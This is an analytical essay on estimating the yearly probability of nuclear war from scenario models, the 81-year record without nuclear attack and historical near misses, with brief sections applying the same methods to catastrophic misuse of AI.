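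Barrett and colleagues then ran the model 10,000 times, each time drawing new values for the uncertain inputs from their ranges. They did this for two cases: "Danger Calm", in which leaders might believe a false alarm at any time, and "Safe Calm", in which they would believe one only during a crisis. The results are estimates of the yearly probability that either country launches missiles in response to a false alarm.

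| | Danger Calm | Safe Calm |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 90% interval | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |

These figures come from the June 2013 preprint. Barrett and colleagues note that the published article differs significantly from it, but the article's supplement, *Appendix and Supplement* (2013), has the same alarm counts and assumptions about launch decisions.

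The estimated risk depends heavily on whether a false alarm can be dangerous outside a crisis. Assuming that it can't, as Safe Calm does, halves the mean and cuts the median by two-thirds. In the model, the two countries spend less than 0.2% of their time in a crisis, but that time accounts for about half of the Danger Calm risk, so a day of crisis is several hundred times as dangerous as an ordinary day. Ordinary days account for the other half because there are so many of them. Governments can concentrate on avoiding crises and handling them well if Safe Calm is correct, but under Danger Calm the way they run their missile forces in quiet years matters just as much.

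I would not rely on the totals. The model covers one kind of war between two countries, but its mean is eight times the yearly risk that the median expert in 2024 gave for all nuclear catastrophes above 10 million deaths. Some inputs probably push the result too high. Barrett and colleagues say that the chance of a crisis comes mostly from Cold War history and that the broad ranges probably overstate some failure rates. But the model leaves out many ways warning systems could fail, which pushes the result down. The alarm counts were already thirty years old in 2013, because the American command that runs the warning system has not released such figures since the mid-1980s. The formula for unprecedented events also offsets part of the benefit of rarer false alarms, because officers would have dismissed fewer of them and the model would put a higher probability on their taking the next one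 seriously.

Comparisons between policies are more reliable than the absolute estimates. If both countries convincingly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time to decide, and the median would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% in Danger Calm and from 0.3% to 0.03% in Safe Calm. If each country took its forces off alert half the time, without the other being able to tell when, the risk would fall by about half. Nobody knows how likely a leader is to launch, but that probability multiplies the risk both before and after a policy change, so much of the uncertainty cancels in the ratio. Barrett and colleagues recommend giving less weight to specific values than to ranges and overall trends.

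### Fourteen ways to start a nuclear war

In 2018, Baum and colleagues (two of whom had worked on the false-alarm model) tried to identify every important path to nuclear war, defined as one state attacking another with nuclear weapons. They found 14 scenarios and sorted them by what the attacking state believes.

In six scenarios, a nuclear-armed state uses nuclear weapons first, knowing that nobody has attacked it with them. The conflict may begin as a conventional war in which the state is a main combatant, a proxy war in which it supports another party, or a crisis without fighting. In each case, the state may escalate deliberately, or the conflict may escalate against its wishes, for example when a conventional operation unintentionally threatens the other side's nuclear forces.

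In the other eight, the state wrongly believes that a nuclear attack on it has already begun. Four of these start with a real explosion that was not an act of war:

- somebody sets off a state's weapon without authority
- a terrorist group sets off a bomb it has built
- a state's weapon explodes by accident on its own soil
- a state's weapon explodes by accident on foreign soil

The remaining four are false alarms caused by a military exercise, a harmless event such as a research rocket, human error or a technical fault.

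Deterrence should work best in the three scenarios in which a state escalates deliberately. The other eleven involve some kind of mistake. Baum and colleagues say that this raises questions about how reliable deterrence is, but they don't claim that mistakes account for most of the risk, because the number of scenarios doesn't show how likely each one is.

The total is a sum over the two groups:

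rate of nuclear war = (λT × PT) + (λF × PF)

Here λT is the yearly rate of threats that could provoke a deliberate first strike, and PT is the chance that such a threat does provoke one. λF is the yearly rate of false beliefs that a nuclear attack is under way, and PF is the chance that the state responds to such a belief by launching.

The equation is simple but hard to fill in, because tension raises all four numbers at the same time. In an invented example, nine years out of ten have one dangerous event with a 0.1% chance of leading to war, and the tenth year has five, each with a 2% chance. The average risk is about 1.1% a year. An analyst who averaged the number of events (1.4) and the chance per event (0.29%) across the ten years, then multiplied the two averages, would get 0.4%.

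Baum and colleagues do not estimate a total probability of nuclear war, because they think any estimate made now would take considerable guesswork and would probably be quite mistaken. They compiled 60 historical incidents that might have led to nuclear war, but an incident helps in estimating a probability only if it is clear how close it came to war, and historians disagree about that. They found no incidents for two of their scenarios, unwanted escalation from a proxy war and an accidental explosion on foreign soil. Their list is also more complete for the United States, which is relatively open about its incidents, so raw counts would overstate the American share of accidents.

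They nevertheless reject the view that quantifying the risk is hopeless, and leave it to later research with more detailed chains and more data. There is a strong case for waiting, because Hellman, like Barrett and colleagues, had to estimate the probability of a decision that no leader has ever taken, and the results depended heavily on that estimate. A model with 14 scenarios would need at least 14 such estimates.

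### Using the method for dangerous AI

An analyst could build the same kind of chain for a slow takeoff. As an invented example, suppose that holders of dangerous AI make ten attempts a year to use it to cause mass harm, and that 20% of the attempts get past the safeguards. Between 1% and 10% of those succeed, and between 1% and 50% of the successes grow into a catastrophe. The product runs from 0.02% to 10% a year, which is useless as a forecast.

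The chain still shows where the uncertainty is. The last step alone accounts for a factor of fifty, so research should go there first; counting the attempts more precisely would barely narrow the range. Halving the number of attempts, or the share that gets past the safeguards, halves the risk on this path whatever the later numbers are. Hellman similarly argues that the Concorde's tyre failures deserved attention whether or not anyone had estimated the chance of a crash. Baum and colleagues also point out that a chain suggests a separate remedy for each step, even when nobody can put numbers on them.

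Two weaknesses of the nuclear models would be worse in models of AI risk. Barrett and colleagues treat false alarms as random, which is reasonable for a faulty computer chip, but they concede that terrorists might time an attack to coincide with a crisis. People who misuse AI will also adapt. If safeguards close one path, some attempts will move to another, and the total risk will fall by less than the model predicts. The second weakness is that a model covers only the paths its author has thought of. Baum and colleagues could draw on seven decades of nuclear history for their list, but new AI capabilities can open paths that did not exist the year before.

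## What the years without nuclear war can show

A scenario model has no data for steps that have never happened. The alternative is to look only at the outcome. No state has attacked another with a nuclear weapon in the 81 years since August 1945. That record is evidence that the risk is not enormous, but it does little to show which experts' estimates are more accurate.

### How likely a quiet record is

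If the yearly risk p were constant, the chance of 81 quiet years in a row would be (1 − p)^81.

| Yearly risk | Chance of 81 quiet years |
|---|---|
| 0.05% | 96% |
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 0.25% | 82% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 2% | 19% |
| 3.6% | 5% |
| 10% | 0.02% |

The record since 1945 of no nuclear war is about twice as likely if the risk is 0.1% a year as if it is 1%. Someone who thought these two rates equally plausible in 1945 should now give the lower one about two chances in three, while someone who thought 1% four times as plausible should still think it about twice as plausible. The estimates of the 2024 survey's median expert (0.25%) and median superforecaster (0.05%) are even harder to tell apart, since the record is only 1.2 times as likely at the lower rate. It would take about 330 years without nuclear war for the record to be twenty times as likely at 0.1% as at 1%.

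Statisticians who study war also find that long periods of peace can occur by chance. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) advises waiting three times the average interval between wars before announcing a decline, because a gap that long has only a 5% chance if wars arrive at random at a constant rate. For wars on the scale of the two world wars, that means waiting 300 years. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) simulated the period from 1823 to 2003 many times with a constant rate of war. In 62% of the simulations, there was a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as 1940 to 2003, when only five wars that ranked among the deadliest quarter began.

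The record does set a ceiling. At 3.6% a year, the chance of 81 quiet years is 5%, and at any higher rate it is lower. Statisticians call this the 95% upper bound:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/81) ≈ 3.6%

The 3.6% ceiling on yearly risk also applies to full-scale nuclear war, but it does not mean that the yearly risk has a 95% probability of being below 3.6%. *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018) explains the mistake with a physics experiment that finds no events when a model predicts three on average. That result has a 5% chance if the model is true, but nobody can work out the chance that the model is true without judging how plausible it was before the experiment.

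### The choice of starting assumption

A prior is a probability distribution that represents what someone believes before seeing the data. The formula 1/(n + 2), which Barrett and colleagues applied to leaders' launch decisions, is Laplace's rule of succession. It assumes a uniform prior, which treats every rate as equally likely. For n = 81 years without nuclear war, it gives a risk of 1/83, or 1.2%, for next year. The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a prior that puts more weight on rates near 0 and 100%, which gives 0.5/(n + 1), or 0.6%. Both priors are standard choices for someone with no other information about the rate, but the uniform prior gives twice the risk.

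Laplace applied his rule to the sunrise. Assuming 1,826,213 days of history, each with a sunrise, he put the chance of no sunrise tomorrow at one in 1,826,215. *A Natural Law of Succession* recounts this and notes that critics have accused the rule of giving novel events both too much probability and too little. For nuclear war, the main worry is that it overstates the risk. Its uniform prior implies a 90% chance, before any evidence, that the yearly risk is above 10%, which few people would have accepted even in 1945.

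As Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023) point out in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, the rule also gives zero probability to any claim that a pattern will hold forever, however long it has held, and so to the view that nuclear war will never happen. Yet the political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that deterrence makes the probability of nuclear war close to zero. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that the yearly risk is exactly zero and spreads the other 50% evenly over all possible rates. After 81 years without nuclear war, that person should be 99% sure that it is impossible, and their average estimate of the yearly risk falls to about 0.015%, roughly one-eightieth of Laplace's figure.

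That certainty arises because most of the rates in the spread-out half are far too high to fit the record. If the alternative to zero risk is instead a yearly risk of 0.5%, the same 81 years raise the probability that nuclear war is impossible only from 50% to 60%, and the average yearly risk is 0.2%.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a further reason to distrust very low risk estimates. The argument behind an estimate may be flawed, and the estimate has to account for that chance. If Waltz's argument has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the yearly risk of nuclear war would be 1% in that case, the overall yearly risk is at least 0.1%, even if the risk is near zero when the argument is right.

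Laplace's rule also depends on how one divides up time. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine a region that has had no earthquakes for a decade. A seismologist who treats the decade as one trial gives a two-thirds chance of another quiet decade, but a colleague who treats it as ten yearly trials gives 11/21, or 52%. They propose a formula that does not depend on the unit. After T quiet years, the chance of t more is

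1 / (1 + t/T)

For the nuclear record, the choice of time unit hardly matters. The chance of an attack in the next ten years is about 10% if each decade counts as a trial, and about 11% if each year does or if the new formula is used. The formula also implies a 50% chance of an attack by 2107, when the period without one would be twice as long as it is now.

The estimates also depend on the starting date. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* would start the record when two countries had nuclear weapons, on the ground that no nuclear war was possible before then. Starting in 1949 leaves 77 years, an upper bound of 3.8% and a Laplace estimate of 1.3%. That reasoning is not quite right, because the United States bombed Hiroshima when no other country had nuclear weapons, and Baum and colleagues list the Second World War as the one actual nuclear war. If the record starts in 1945, counting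 that year as one with an attack doubles the Laplace estimate to 2.4%. However, Sevilla and Erdil advise against counting an event used to set the start of the record. Japan also could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, so 1945 is poor evidence about rivals who can.

### Crisis years and an unknown rate

All of these estimates treat the rate as constant. Baum and colleagues instead model each state as having an inclination to use nuclear weapons, which must cross a threshold before it uses them. Tension and false alarms raise the inclination. A more hawkish president or the availability of smaller warheads may lower the threshold. The risk is highest when the inclination is close to the threshold, which may last only days.

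Slow-moving indicators miss these peaks. The Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has published since 1947, shows the danger as minutes to midnight. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, notes that the Cuban missile crisis came during a period when the clock showed the risk declining. The attempted coup against the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 came in the period the clock rated safest.

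Counting quiet years also misses peaks in risk. Suppose the risk was 50% in 1962, the top of Kennedy's range, and 0.1% in each of the other 80 years. The chance of no attack in all 81 years is then 46%, almost the same as the 44% for a constant risk of 1% a year. We can't tell from the record which history is right, but next year's risk depends on it. With a constant rate, next year's risk is 1%. In the other history it is 0.1%, unless there is another crisis like Cuba, in which case it might be 50%.

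Even if the rate is constant, an observer who doesn't know it should lower their estimate a little with each quiet year. In the earlier case of a yearly risk that is either 0.1% or 2%, 81 quiet years lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 17% and the average from 1.05% to 0.43%. *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip*, a post on the EA Forum, shows how this affects long-range forecasts. At a fixed 5% a year, the chance of a quiet century is 0.6%. If the forecaster starts at 5% and revises the estimate as the years pass, the chance is 17%. With inputs described in the post as more realistic, such revision lowers the chance of war within a century from 76% to 57%.

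The estimate in these examples falls even though the danger stays the same. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) finds the same problem in measurements of AI agents, which seem less likely to fail per minute the longer a task goes on. Averaging over tasks with different but constant failure rates would produce that pattern, because the tasks with high rates drop out early. A falling estimate of nuclear risk is therefore not evidence that governments have become better at avoiding war. The estimate also assumes that the yearly risk will be the same in the future as it was in the quiet years, and a new arms race could change it.

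### Survivorship and the anthropic shadow

If a catastrophe had killed everyone, nobody would be alive to count the years. People can therefore only ever find a past without one. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this makes history look safer than it was. In their simplest model, P is the chance of a catastrophe in some period and Q the chance that humanity survives it. Among worlds that still have people in them, the share that went through the catastrophe is

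PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If a supervolcano has an even chance of erupting and humanity has a one in ten chance of surviving the eruption, an eruption will have happened in only 1/11 of the cases where humanity survives. The true chance of an eruption, 1/2, is 5.5 times as high. As the chance of surviving an eruption approaches zero, this ratio grows without limit, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we can learn nothing reliable from history about events that would certainly end humanity. Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark had made a similar argument about cosmic events that could destroy planets in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005).

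Thomas (2024) replies in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that beliefs should depend on the evidence people have, whether or not they could have had other evidence. He begins with a familiar example of biased sampling, in which a woman who fishes with a net that has six-inch holes learns little about the number of small fish in the pond. But if she knows that somebody designed the net to catch every fish there, the large holes are good evidence that there are no small fish. In the same way, the fact that life has survived for a long time is evidence that fatal eruptions are rare.

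Suppose there have been two eruptions in 22 generations, neither of them fatal. Two eruptions are about 5,000 times as likely if the chance per generation is 1/11 as if it is 1/2. The probability that neither was fatal is Q², where Q is the chance of surviving an eruption. It is the same in both cases, so it cancels, and the best estimate is the observed frequency, 1/11. The factor of 5.5 applies when the chance is known to be 1/2 and the aim is to predict how many eruptions survivors would find. Multiplying the observed frequency by 5.5 ignores how unlikely anyone was to survive if the chance were 1/2, an error Thomas compares to neglecting the base rate of a disease when interpreting a test.

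His other argument uses an observer on Mars, Jill, whose planet has no such volcanoes. She could have watched life on Earth end, so nobody would say that her evidence suffers from survivorship bias. Jack, on Earth, knows everything she knows about Earth's history. The only difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and Thomas sees no way for that to be evidence about how often volcanoes erupt. He admits that his analysis relies on a contested view of when people should match their beliefs to known chances. Some philosophers think that learning who you are favours worlds with fewer people in them, which would complicate Jill's reasoning as well as Jack's. The case for Thomas's conclusion is still strong, because the alternative would upset ordinary reasoning about coin flips whenever a flip affected how many people exist.

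The dispute barely matters for nuclear war. Scouras argues that there is no credible scenario in which a nuclear war kills everyone, so survivors would be able to count it. Ćirković and colleagues list global nuclear war among the possible threats to human existence. But even if there had been a 50% chance of such a war since 1945, and a 10% chance that it would kill everyone, their formula implies that survivors would underestimate the chance of war by a factor of only 1.06. For a war that kills 10 million people, the factor is practically 1.

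### A few quiet years with dangerous AI

Suppose that many holders have dangerous AI for five years and there is no catastrophe. The upper bound on the yearly risk is then

1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 45%

At 45% a year, five quiet years would still have a 5% chance. The table shows how slowly the estimates come down.

| Quiet years | 95% upper bound | Laplace's rule | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 33% | 25% |
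| 5 | 45% | 14% | 8.3% |
| 10 | 26% | 8.3% | 4.5% |
| 20 | 14% | 4.5% | 2.4% |
| 81 | 3.6% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

Five years without a catastrophe would be strong evidence against a yearly risk of 50%. But they would have a 59% chance of happening if the yearly risk were 10% and a 95% chance if it were 1%, so they would shift the odds toward 1% over 10% by a factor of only 1.6. If the risk were 10% a year and stayed there, the chance of a catastrophe in the following ten years would be 65%.

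When the record is short, the Laplace and Jeffreys figures mostly reflect the prior, and the choice of time unit matters more. After five years without a catastrophe, the chance of one in the next five is 33% if the five years count as a single trial, 45% with yearly trials, and 50% with Sevilla and Erdil's formula. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their formula performs especially badly when the record is short and there are good reasons to expect a long wait before the event. Anyone who has such reasons about AI should include them in the prior, where they will determine most of the answer.

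It is also hard to say when to start counting, because AI becomes dangerous gradually, whereas nuclear weapons were first tested on a known date. Including years when AI systems were too weak to do mass harm would make the record look more reassuring than it is.

Survivorship bias could matter more for AI than for nuclear war if the AI catastrophe is one that nobody would survive. If Thomas is right, quiet years count as ordinary evidence even then. An attack that killed thousands or millions would leave plenty of people to record it, so survivorship bias would matter little.

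The largest difficulty is that the yearly risk would change, rising as AI became more capable and falling as safety research advanced. At the research productivity that *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* fits to its data, a month of research at the usual share of effort removes 8.3% of all later hazard, enough to halve it in about eight months if capability stood still. But in a slow takeoff, capability would keep growing. If it grew faster than safety research could offset, and the yearly risk began at 1% and doubled every year, the chance of getting through the first five years would be 72%, and the risk in the sixth would be 32%.

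## The record of near misses

The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is not enough evidence to distinguish a yearly risk of 0.1% from one of 1%, but near misses provide more. Bombers crashed with nuclear weapons on board, warning computers gave false alarms of attack, and at least one submarine captain seems to have talked of firing a nuclear torpedo. The risk was high if such events often came within one decision of war, and low if they never came close. Historians disagree about how close the same incidents came, largely because the details are hard to establish.

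### Goldsboro, 1961

On 24 January 1961, an American B-52 bomber lost a wing over North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell near Goldsboro. One broke apart on the ground after its parachute failed. The other landed largely intact, but five of its six failsafe devices had failed, according to Baum and colleagues. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, later attributed the escape to "the failure of two wires to cross". A weapons engineer who reviewed the accident in 1969 disputed the number of devices but also concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented an explosion.

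Suppose each of the six devices had a one in ten chance of failing in a crash, independently of the others. Exactly five would then fail in about one crash in 18,500. It is much more likely that the breakup of the aircraft disabled several at once. Engineers who multiply the failure rates of separate safeguards will greatly underestimate the chance that they fail together if one event can defeat most of them.

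The Goldsboro accident came very close to causing a nuclear explosion in North Carolina. That explosion would have led to nuclear war only if American leaders had mistaken it for a Soviet attack and retaliated, and nobody knows how likely that was.

### The submarine B-59, 1962

On 27 October 1962, the US Navy harassed the submarine B-59 near Cuba, one of four that the Soviet Union had sent with nuclear torpedoes. Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014) write in *Too Close for Comfort*, a study for the London policy institute Chatham House, that the misunderstanding arose because nobody told the captains that US ships would drop practice depth charges to make submarines surface, although Washington had told Moscow.

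The best-known account comes from Vadim Orlov, an officer on board, whose recollections the Russian researcher Alexander Mozgovoi published in *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002). Orlov describes the captain, Valentin Savitsky, shouting "We will die, but we will sink them all", then controlling his anger, consulting second captain Vasili Arkhipov and the deputy political officer, and deciding to surface. In the popular version, Arkhipov alone vetoed the launch while the other two officers wanted to fire. This version, for which Baum and colleagues cite a newspaper report of October 2002, goes well beyond Orlov's text.

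The historian Svetlana Savranskaya, who interviewed survivors and studied declassified documents, gives a less dramatic but still alarming account. In *New Sources on the Role of Soviet Submarines in the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Savranskaya (2005) concluded that poor communications and faulty equipment might have led Soviet commanders to contemplate using nuclear weapons more than once, and that American forces did not know of the danger. Two years later she reported the view of B-59's communications officer, who agreed that Arkhipov had helped to calm the captain but said the crew never came close to firing the torpedo deliberately. He worried more about an accident or an equipment failure.

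Arkhipov made his only known public statement about B-59 in a talk in Moscow in 1997. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington that publishes declassified documents, describes him as very unhappy with the claim that the crew had nearly used the torpedo. He regarded it as part of a campaign to defame Soviet naval leaders. As a retired vice-admiral, he had reasons to defend the navy, and Orlov was recalling events forty years old, so neither is an ideal witness. The Russian documents on the submarines' mission could help settle the question, but they are still classified.

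The sources also conflict on whether the crew could launch without an order from Moscow. Lewis and colleagues write that three senior officers had to agree to a launch on B-59, and two on the other submarines. They add that the captain of another submarine, B-130, ordered his torpedoes readied mostly for show, because he feared that his political officer would report him for reluctance.

### The training tape, 1979

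On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missiles, showed a massive Soviet attack. Missile crews went on high alert, bomber crews boarded their aircraft, and the president's emergency command plane took off without him. A technician had loaded a training tape that simulated an attack into a working computer, and the warning system sent the data throughout the nuclear command network. Staff contacted the radar stations, which had detected no missiles. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, officers were sceptical from the start because relations with Moscow were fairly calm.

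Baum and colleagues write that officers ended the emergency conference after six minutes. But according to the National Security Archive's summary of declassified documents, NORAD concluded, eight minutes after its screens had shown 1,400 missiles, that an attack was under way. The two timelines are hard to reconcile.

New procedures kept training tapes off the main system but could not prevent other faults. On 3 June 1980 a faulty computer chip caused a false report of another attack. Three days later the computers produced almost the same false data again, and some bomber crews started their engines, according to *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), an internal White House memorandum. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, warned President Carter to be ready for more false alerts but trusted "human safeguards" to prevent a crisis, as the National Security Archive's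 *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports. Marshal Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, wrote that such alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

The phone call in that title comes from a famous story told by Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. He said that his military assistant, William Odom, woke him at three in the morning to report a Soviet attack, first with a few hundred missiles and then with 2,200, and that he was about to call the president when Odom called again to say it was a false alarm. Unredacted's *False Warning of a Nuclear Missile Attack on the United States* (2012) dates the call to November 1979, while Lewis and colleagues and Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, date it to June 1980. Notes that Odom took at the time, released in 2020, raise doubts about whether the call happened as Brzezinski remembered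 it, and he may have merged two alarms into one. Since historians can't agree on the date of a call to the president's own adviser, they should not be too confident about what a Soviet submarine crew said under water.

### Two scares in the autumn of 1983

On the night of 25 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was covering a shift at the control centre for the Soviet warning satellites. The computers reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Soviet leaders would have had eight to ten minutes to retaliate. Petrov thought that an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he could see no missile trails. He treated the report as false and waited 15 to 20 minutes to find out whether he was right. Sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered the warning.

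Baum and colleagues write that Petrov declined to report the alarm to his superiors, but according to Lewis and colleagues, he reported it as a false alarm. The difference matters because his superiors could have overruled him if he reported it, whereas if he told nobody, his judgement alone decided what the Soviet leadership knew. Lewis and colleagues allow that somebody higher up might also have decided that the alarm was false. They cite a Soviet general, Valery Yarynich, who described false alarms as frequent. Frequent false alarms mean the satellites were unreliable, but they also suggest that senior officers would have been slow to believe a warning.

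Six weeks later, from 7 to 11 November, NATO commanders rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Soviet intelligence was then running a large operation, RYAN, to detect preparations for a surprise attack, and feared that NATO might disguise one as an exercise. Able Archer used a new message format and followed a conventional exercise in which 19,000 American soldiers flew to Europe under radio silence. The White House had taken President Reagan out of the script because his advisers worried about how his participation would look in Moscow. During the exercise, the Soviet Union moved leaders to a bunker and put some nuclear bombers on runway alert.

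Whether Soviet leaders expected an attack is still disputed. In 1984, American intelligence analysts judged that Soviet leaders had not feared imminent war. In 1990, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which had access to secret files, took the danger much more seriously. It found that American officers in Europe had noticed the Soviet alert and chosen not to raise their own alert level. The board thought they had acted correctly but on instinct, since nobody had told them how frightened Soviet leaders might be. The government released the board's report only in 2015, a year after the Chatham House study appeared.

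### The Norwegian rocket, 1995

On 25 January 1995, Russian radar detected a research rocket rising off the northern coast of Norway. It flew like a submarine missile that could explode at high altitude and blind Russia's radar ahead of a larger attack. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but nobody had passed the message to the radar operators. Russian nuclear forces went on full alert. Satellites detected no more launches, and officers declared a false alarm. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had activated the briefcase from which a Russian leader can authorise a launch.

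Barrett and colleagues counted the 1995 Norwegian rocket incident as the only alarm known to have reached the final stage of warning. Baum and colleagues say in one place that it "nearly" led Russia to launch, although they decline to judge how close any incident came. Activating the briefcase let Yeltsin order a launch, but it did not mean he was inclined to. Much of the case for a narrow escape rests on his own statement, and he may have wanted to show that Russia's forces were alert and under his control.

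### Two lists of incidents

Lewis and colleagues describe 13 incidents between 1962 and 2002. They looked for cases in which people considered using nuclear weapons and nearly did so through misjudgement or misperception. They excluded weapons accidents such as Goldsboro, and the Berlin crisis of 1961, in which they think governments deliberately raised the stakes. Some of their cases fit these criteria poorly. During the Arab–Israeli war of 1973, Israel's defence minister, Moshe Dayan, asked the prime minister, Golda Meir, to authorise preparations for a demonstration nuclear explosion, and she refused, which looks like ordinary political control.

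The list that Baum and colleagues compiled is much broader. It contains 59 incidents after 1945, in addition to the Second World War:

| Type of incident | Number |
|---|---|
| Wars and crises that a state might have escalated deliberately | 28 |
| False alarms | 15 |
| Attempts by terrorists or others to get a weapon or its materials, and lapses of control | 8 |
| Escalation that nobody intended | 5 |
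| Weapons accidents | 3 |

Some of the recorded near misses were a long way from war. In 2014 the Islamic State tried to buy "red mercury", a material that does not exist. In 1962 a bear near Duluth, Minnesota, set off an intruder alarm, and a wiring error at an air base in Wisconsin turned the alarm into an order to launch nuclear-armed aircraft. A former missile operator says that his unit on Okinawa received an order to launch 32 nuclear missiles during the Cuban crisis, but others dispute his account, and the incident may not have happened.

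The longest list of near misses, by Baum and colleagues, draws on the Chatham House study but omits two of its 13 cases. One is the alert of British bombers during the Cuban crisis. In the other, an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace on the day of the B-59 confrontation. Soviet fighters chased it, and the American fighters sent to escort it home carried nuclear missiles. The incident alarmed Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, who later wrote to Kennedy that his forces could easily have taken the plane for a nuclear bomber.

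The gaps in the record are systematic. Andrew Bennett, a political scientist, expects the list of known close calls to stay biased and incomplete because governments classify the data. Lewis and colleagues point out that people responsible for errors will rarely want to discuss them in public. Little is publicly known about incidents in China or North Korea, but that is not evidence that none occurred.

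### Luck or safeguards

Lewis and colleagues conclude that the world has been lucky. In their view, individuals have saved it several times, often by breaking the rules, and governments are wrong to credit deterrence alone. Benoît Pelopidas, one of the four researchers, argues in his later work on luck that experts overestimate how well anyone can control a nuclear crisis. The French strategist Bruno Tertrais disagrees. In *"On The Brink"—Really?* (2017), he reviewed the alleged close calls and found none since 1945 that came close to nuclear war. He credits the prudence of leaders and the safeguards around the weapons. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, is almost as sceptical. He thinks there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban missile crisis.

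The cases do not all support the same side. In 1979 the safeguards worked roughly as designed. A second set of sensors contradicted the first, and officers stood their forces down. In 1995 a clerical failure made the second check necessary, and it worked too. The clearest example of useful disobedience is Gervase Cowell's, which is less famous than Petrov's. Britain and the United States had given Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who spied for them, a telephone signal to warn of an imminent Soviet attack. The signal came in November 1962, after Penkovsky's arrest. Cowell, the British intelligence officer in Moscow, should have informed London and Washington, but he told nobody because he guessed, correctly, that the KGB had broken the code.

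B-59 can support either argument. If Arkhipov did refuse to fire, and three officers had to agree to a launch, then the safeguard worked, which supports Tertrais. But the other submarines needed only two officers to agree, so B-59 was safer only because of who happened to be on board, which supports Lewis and colleagues. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as luck. Petrov's decision was prudent and probably reflected his training, but it was chance that he was covering for somebody else that night.

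The disobedience argument also has a weakness. Lists of near misses include rule-breaking that averted a disaster, but people also break rules in ways that raise the danger. Before the 1967 Arab–Israeli war, Israeli teams assembled makeshift nuclear weapons, apparently without specific orders from their leaders. A force whose members often improvise would not obviously be safer than one whose members follow good procedures.

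Tertrais's argument depends on what can be known about incidents that governments have tried to keep secret, and on the future resembling the past. *Strategic Risk Reduction between Nuclear Weapons Possessors*, from the French research institute Ifri, advises diplomats to prioritize risks that arise from conflict between nuclear powers over those from technical incidents. That fits the record well, because most of the false alarms in the lists came on fairly calm days, when officers had good reason to doubt them.

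### Why organisations misread their own failures

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, compared two theories of accidents in his study of American nuclear forces, *The Limits of Safety* (1993). According to the first, organisations can run dangerous technology with very few serious failures if their leaders care about safety, train people well, install backups and learn from mistakes. According to the second, which Sagan came to find more convincing, accidents are bound to happen in systems that are very complex and leave little time to correct errors. Competing interests inside the organisation make this worse, because commanders want their forces ready to fight as well as safe, and units that expect blame hide their mistakes.

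He challenges the faith in backups, which can cause false alarms as well as settle them. In November 1961, American commanders lost contact with both the early warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, and NORAD headquarters, and ordered bomber crews to prepare for takeoff. A single switch had failed at a telephone relay in Colorado, because the phone company had not built the separate circuits it was supposed to provide. A bomber over Greenland reached the radar station and confirmed that it was still there. The air force kept nuclear-armed bombers flying near Thule to make this kind of check, and in January 1968 one of them caught fire and crashed near the radar. If its bombs had exploded, or if the alarm system had misread the crash, Washington could have concluded that the Soviet Union had destroyed the station.

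Raising readiness can weaken control over nuclear weapons. The fighters sent to escort a stray U-2 in October 1962 would normally have carried conventional missiles. Under the rules for a heightened alert they carried nuclear ones, and Sagan found that the only remaining control was the discipline of the pilots, who flew alone. The rules that made the force quicker to respond also left a decision about nuclear use to one junior officer.

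Organisations learn less than they should from such episodes. Each could fix its own fault, but people kept mistaking tests and drills for real attacks. On 28 October 1962, American radar operators reported a missile heading for Florida because a satellite had appeared while a test tape simulating an attack was running. In 1979, NORAD's screens showed a simulated attack as a real one. In January 2018, an employee in Hawaii missed the word "exercise" at the start of a drill and sent the state a warning of an incoming missile, which officials took 38 minutes to cancel.

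Sagan's argument is also limited, because none of these failures led to a war. He shows that safeguards fail more often than their owners believe and that the records understate these failures. His evidence makes it reasonable to raise one's estimate of the risk, but not to put a number on it.

### From incidents to a yearly rate

It is tempting to turn a list of near misses into a probability, using a scenario model with only one step:

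yearly rate of war = incidents per year × chance that an incident becomes war

The historical record suggests a value of about one a year for the first factor. Baum and colleagues list 59 incidents between 1946 and 2018, or about 0.8 a year, and six American alarms reached the second stage of warning between 1977 and 1983, or about 0.9 a year. Lewis and Tertrais disagree about the second factor, and the results depend heavily on it.

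| Chance that an incident becomes war | Yearly risk | Cumulative risk over 45 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 36% |
| 1 in 400 | 0.25% | 11% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 0.05% | 2.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.4% |

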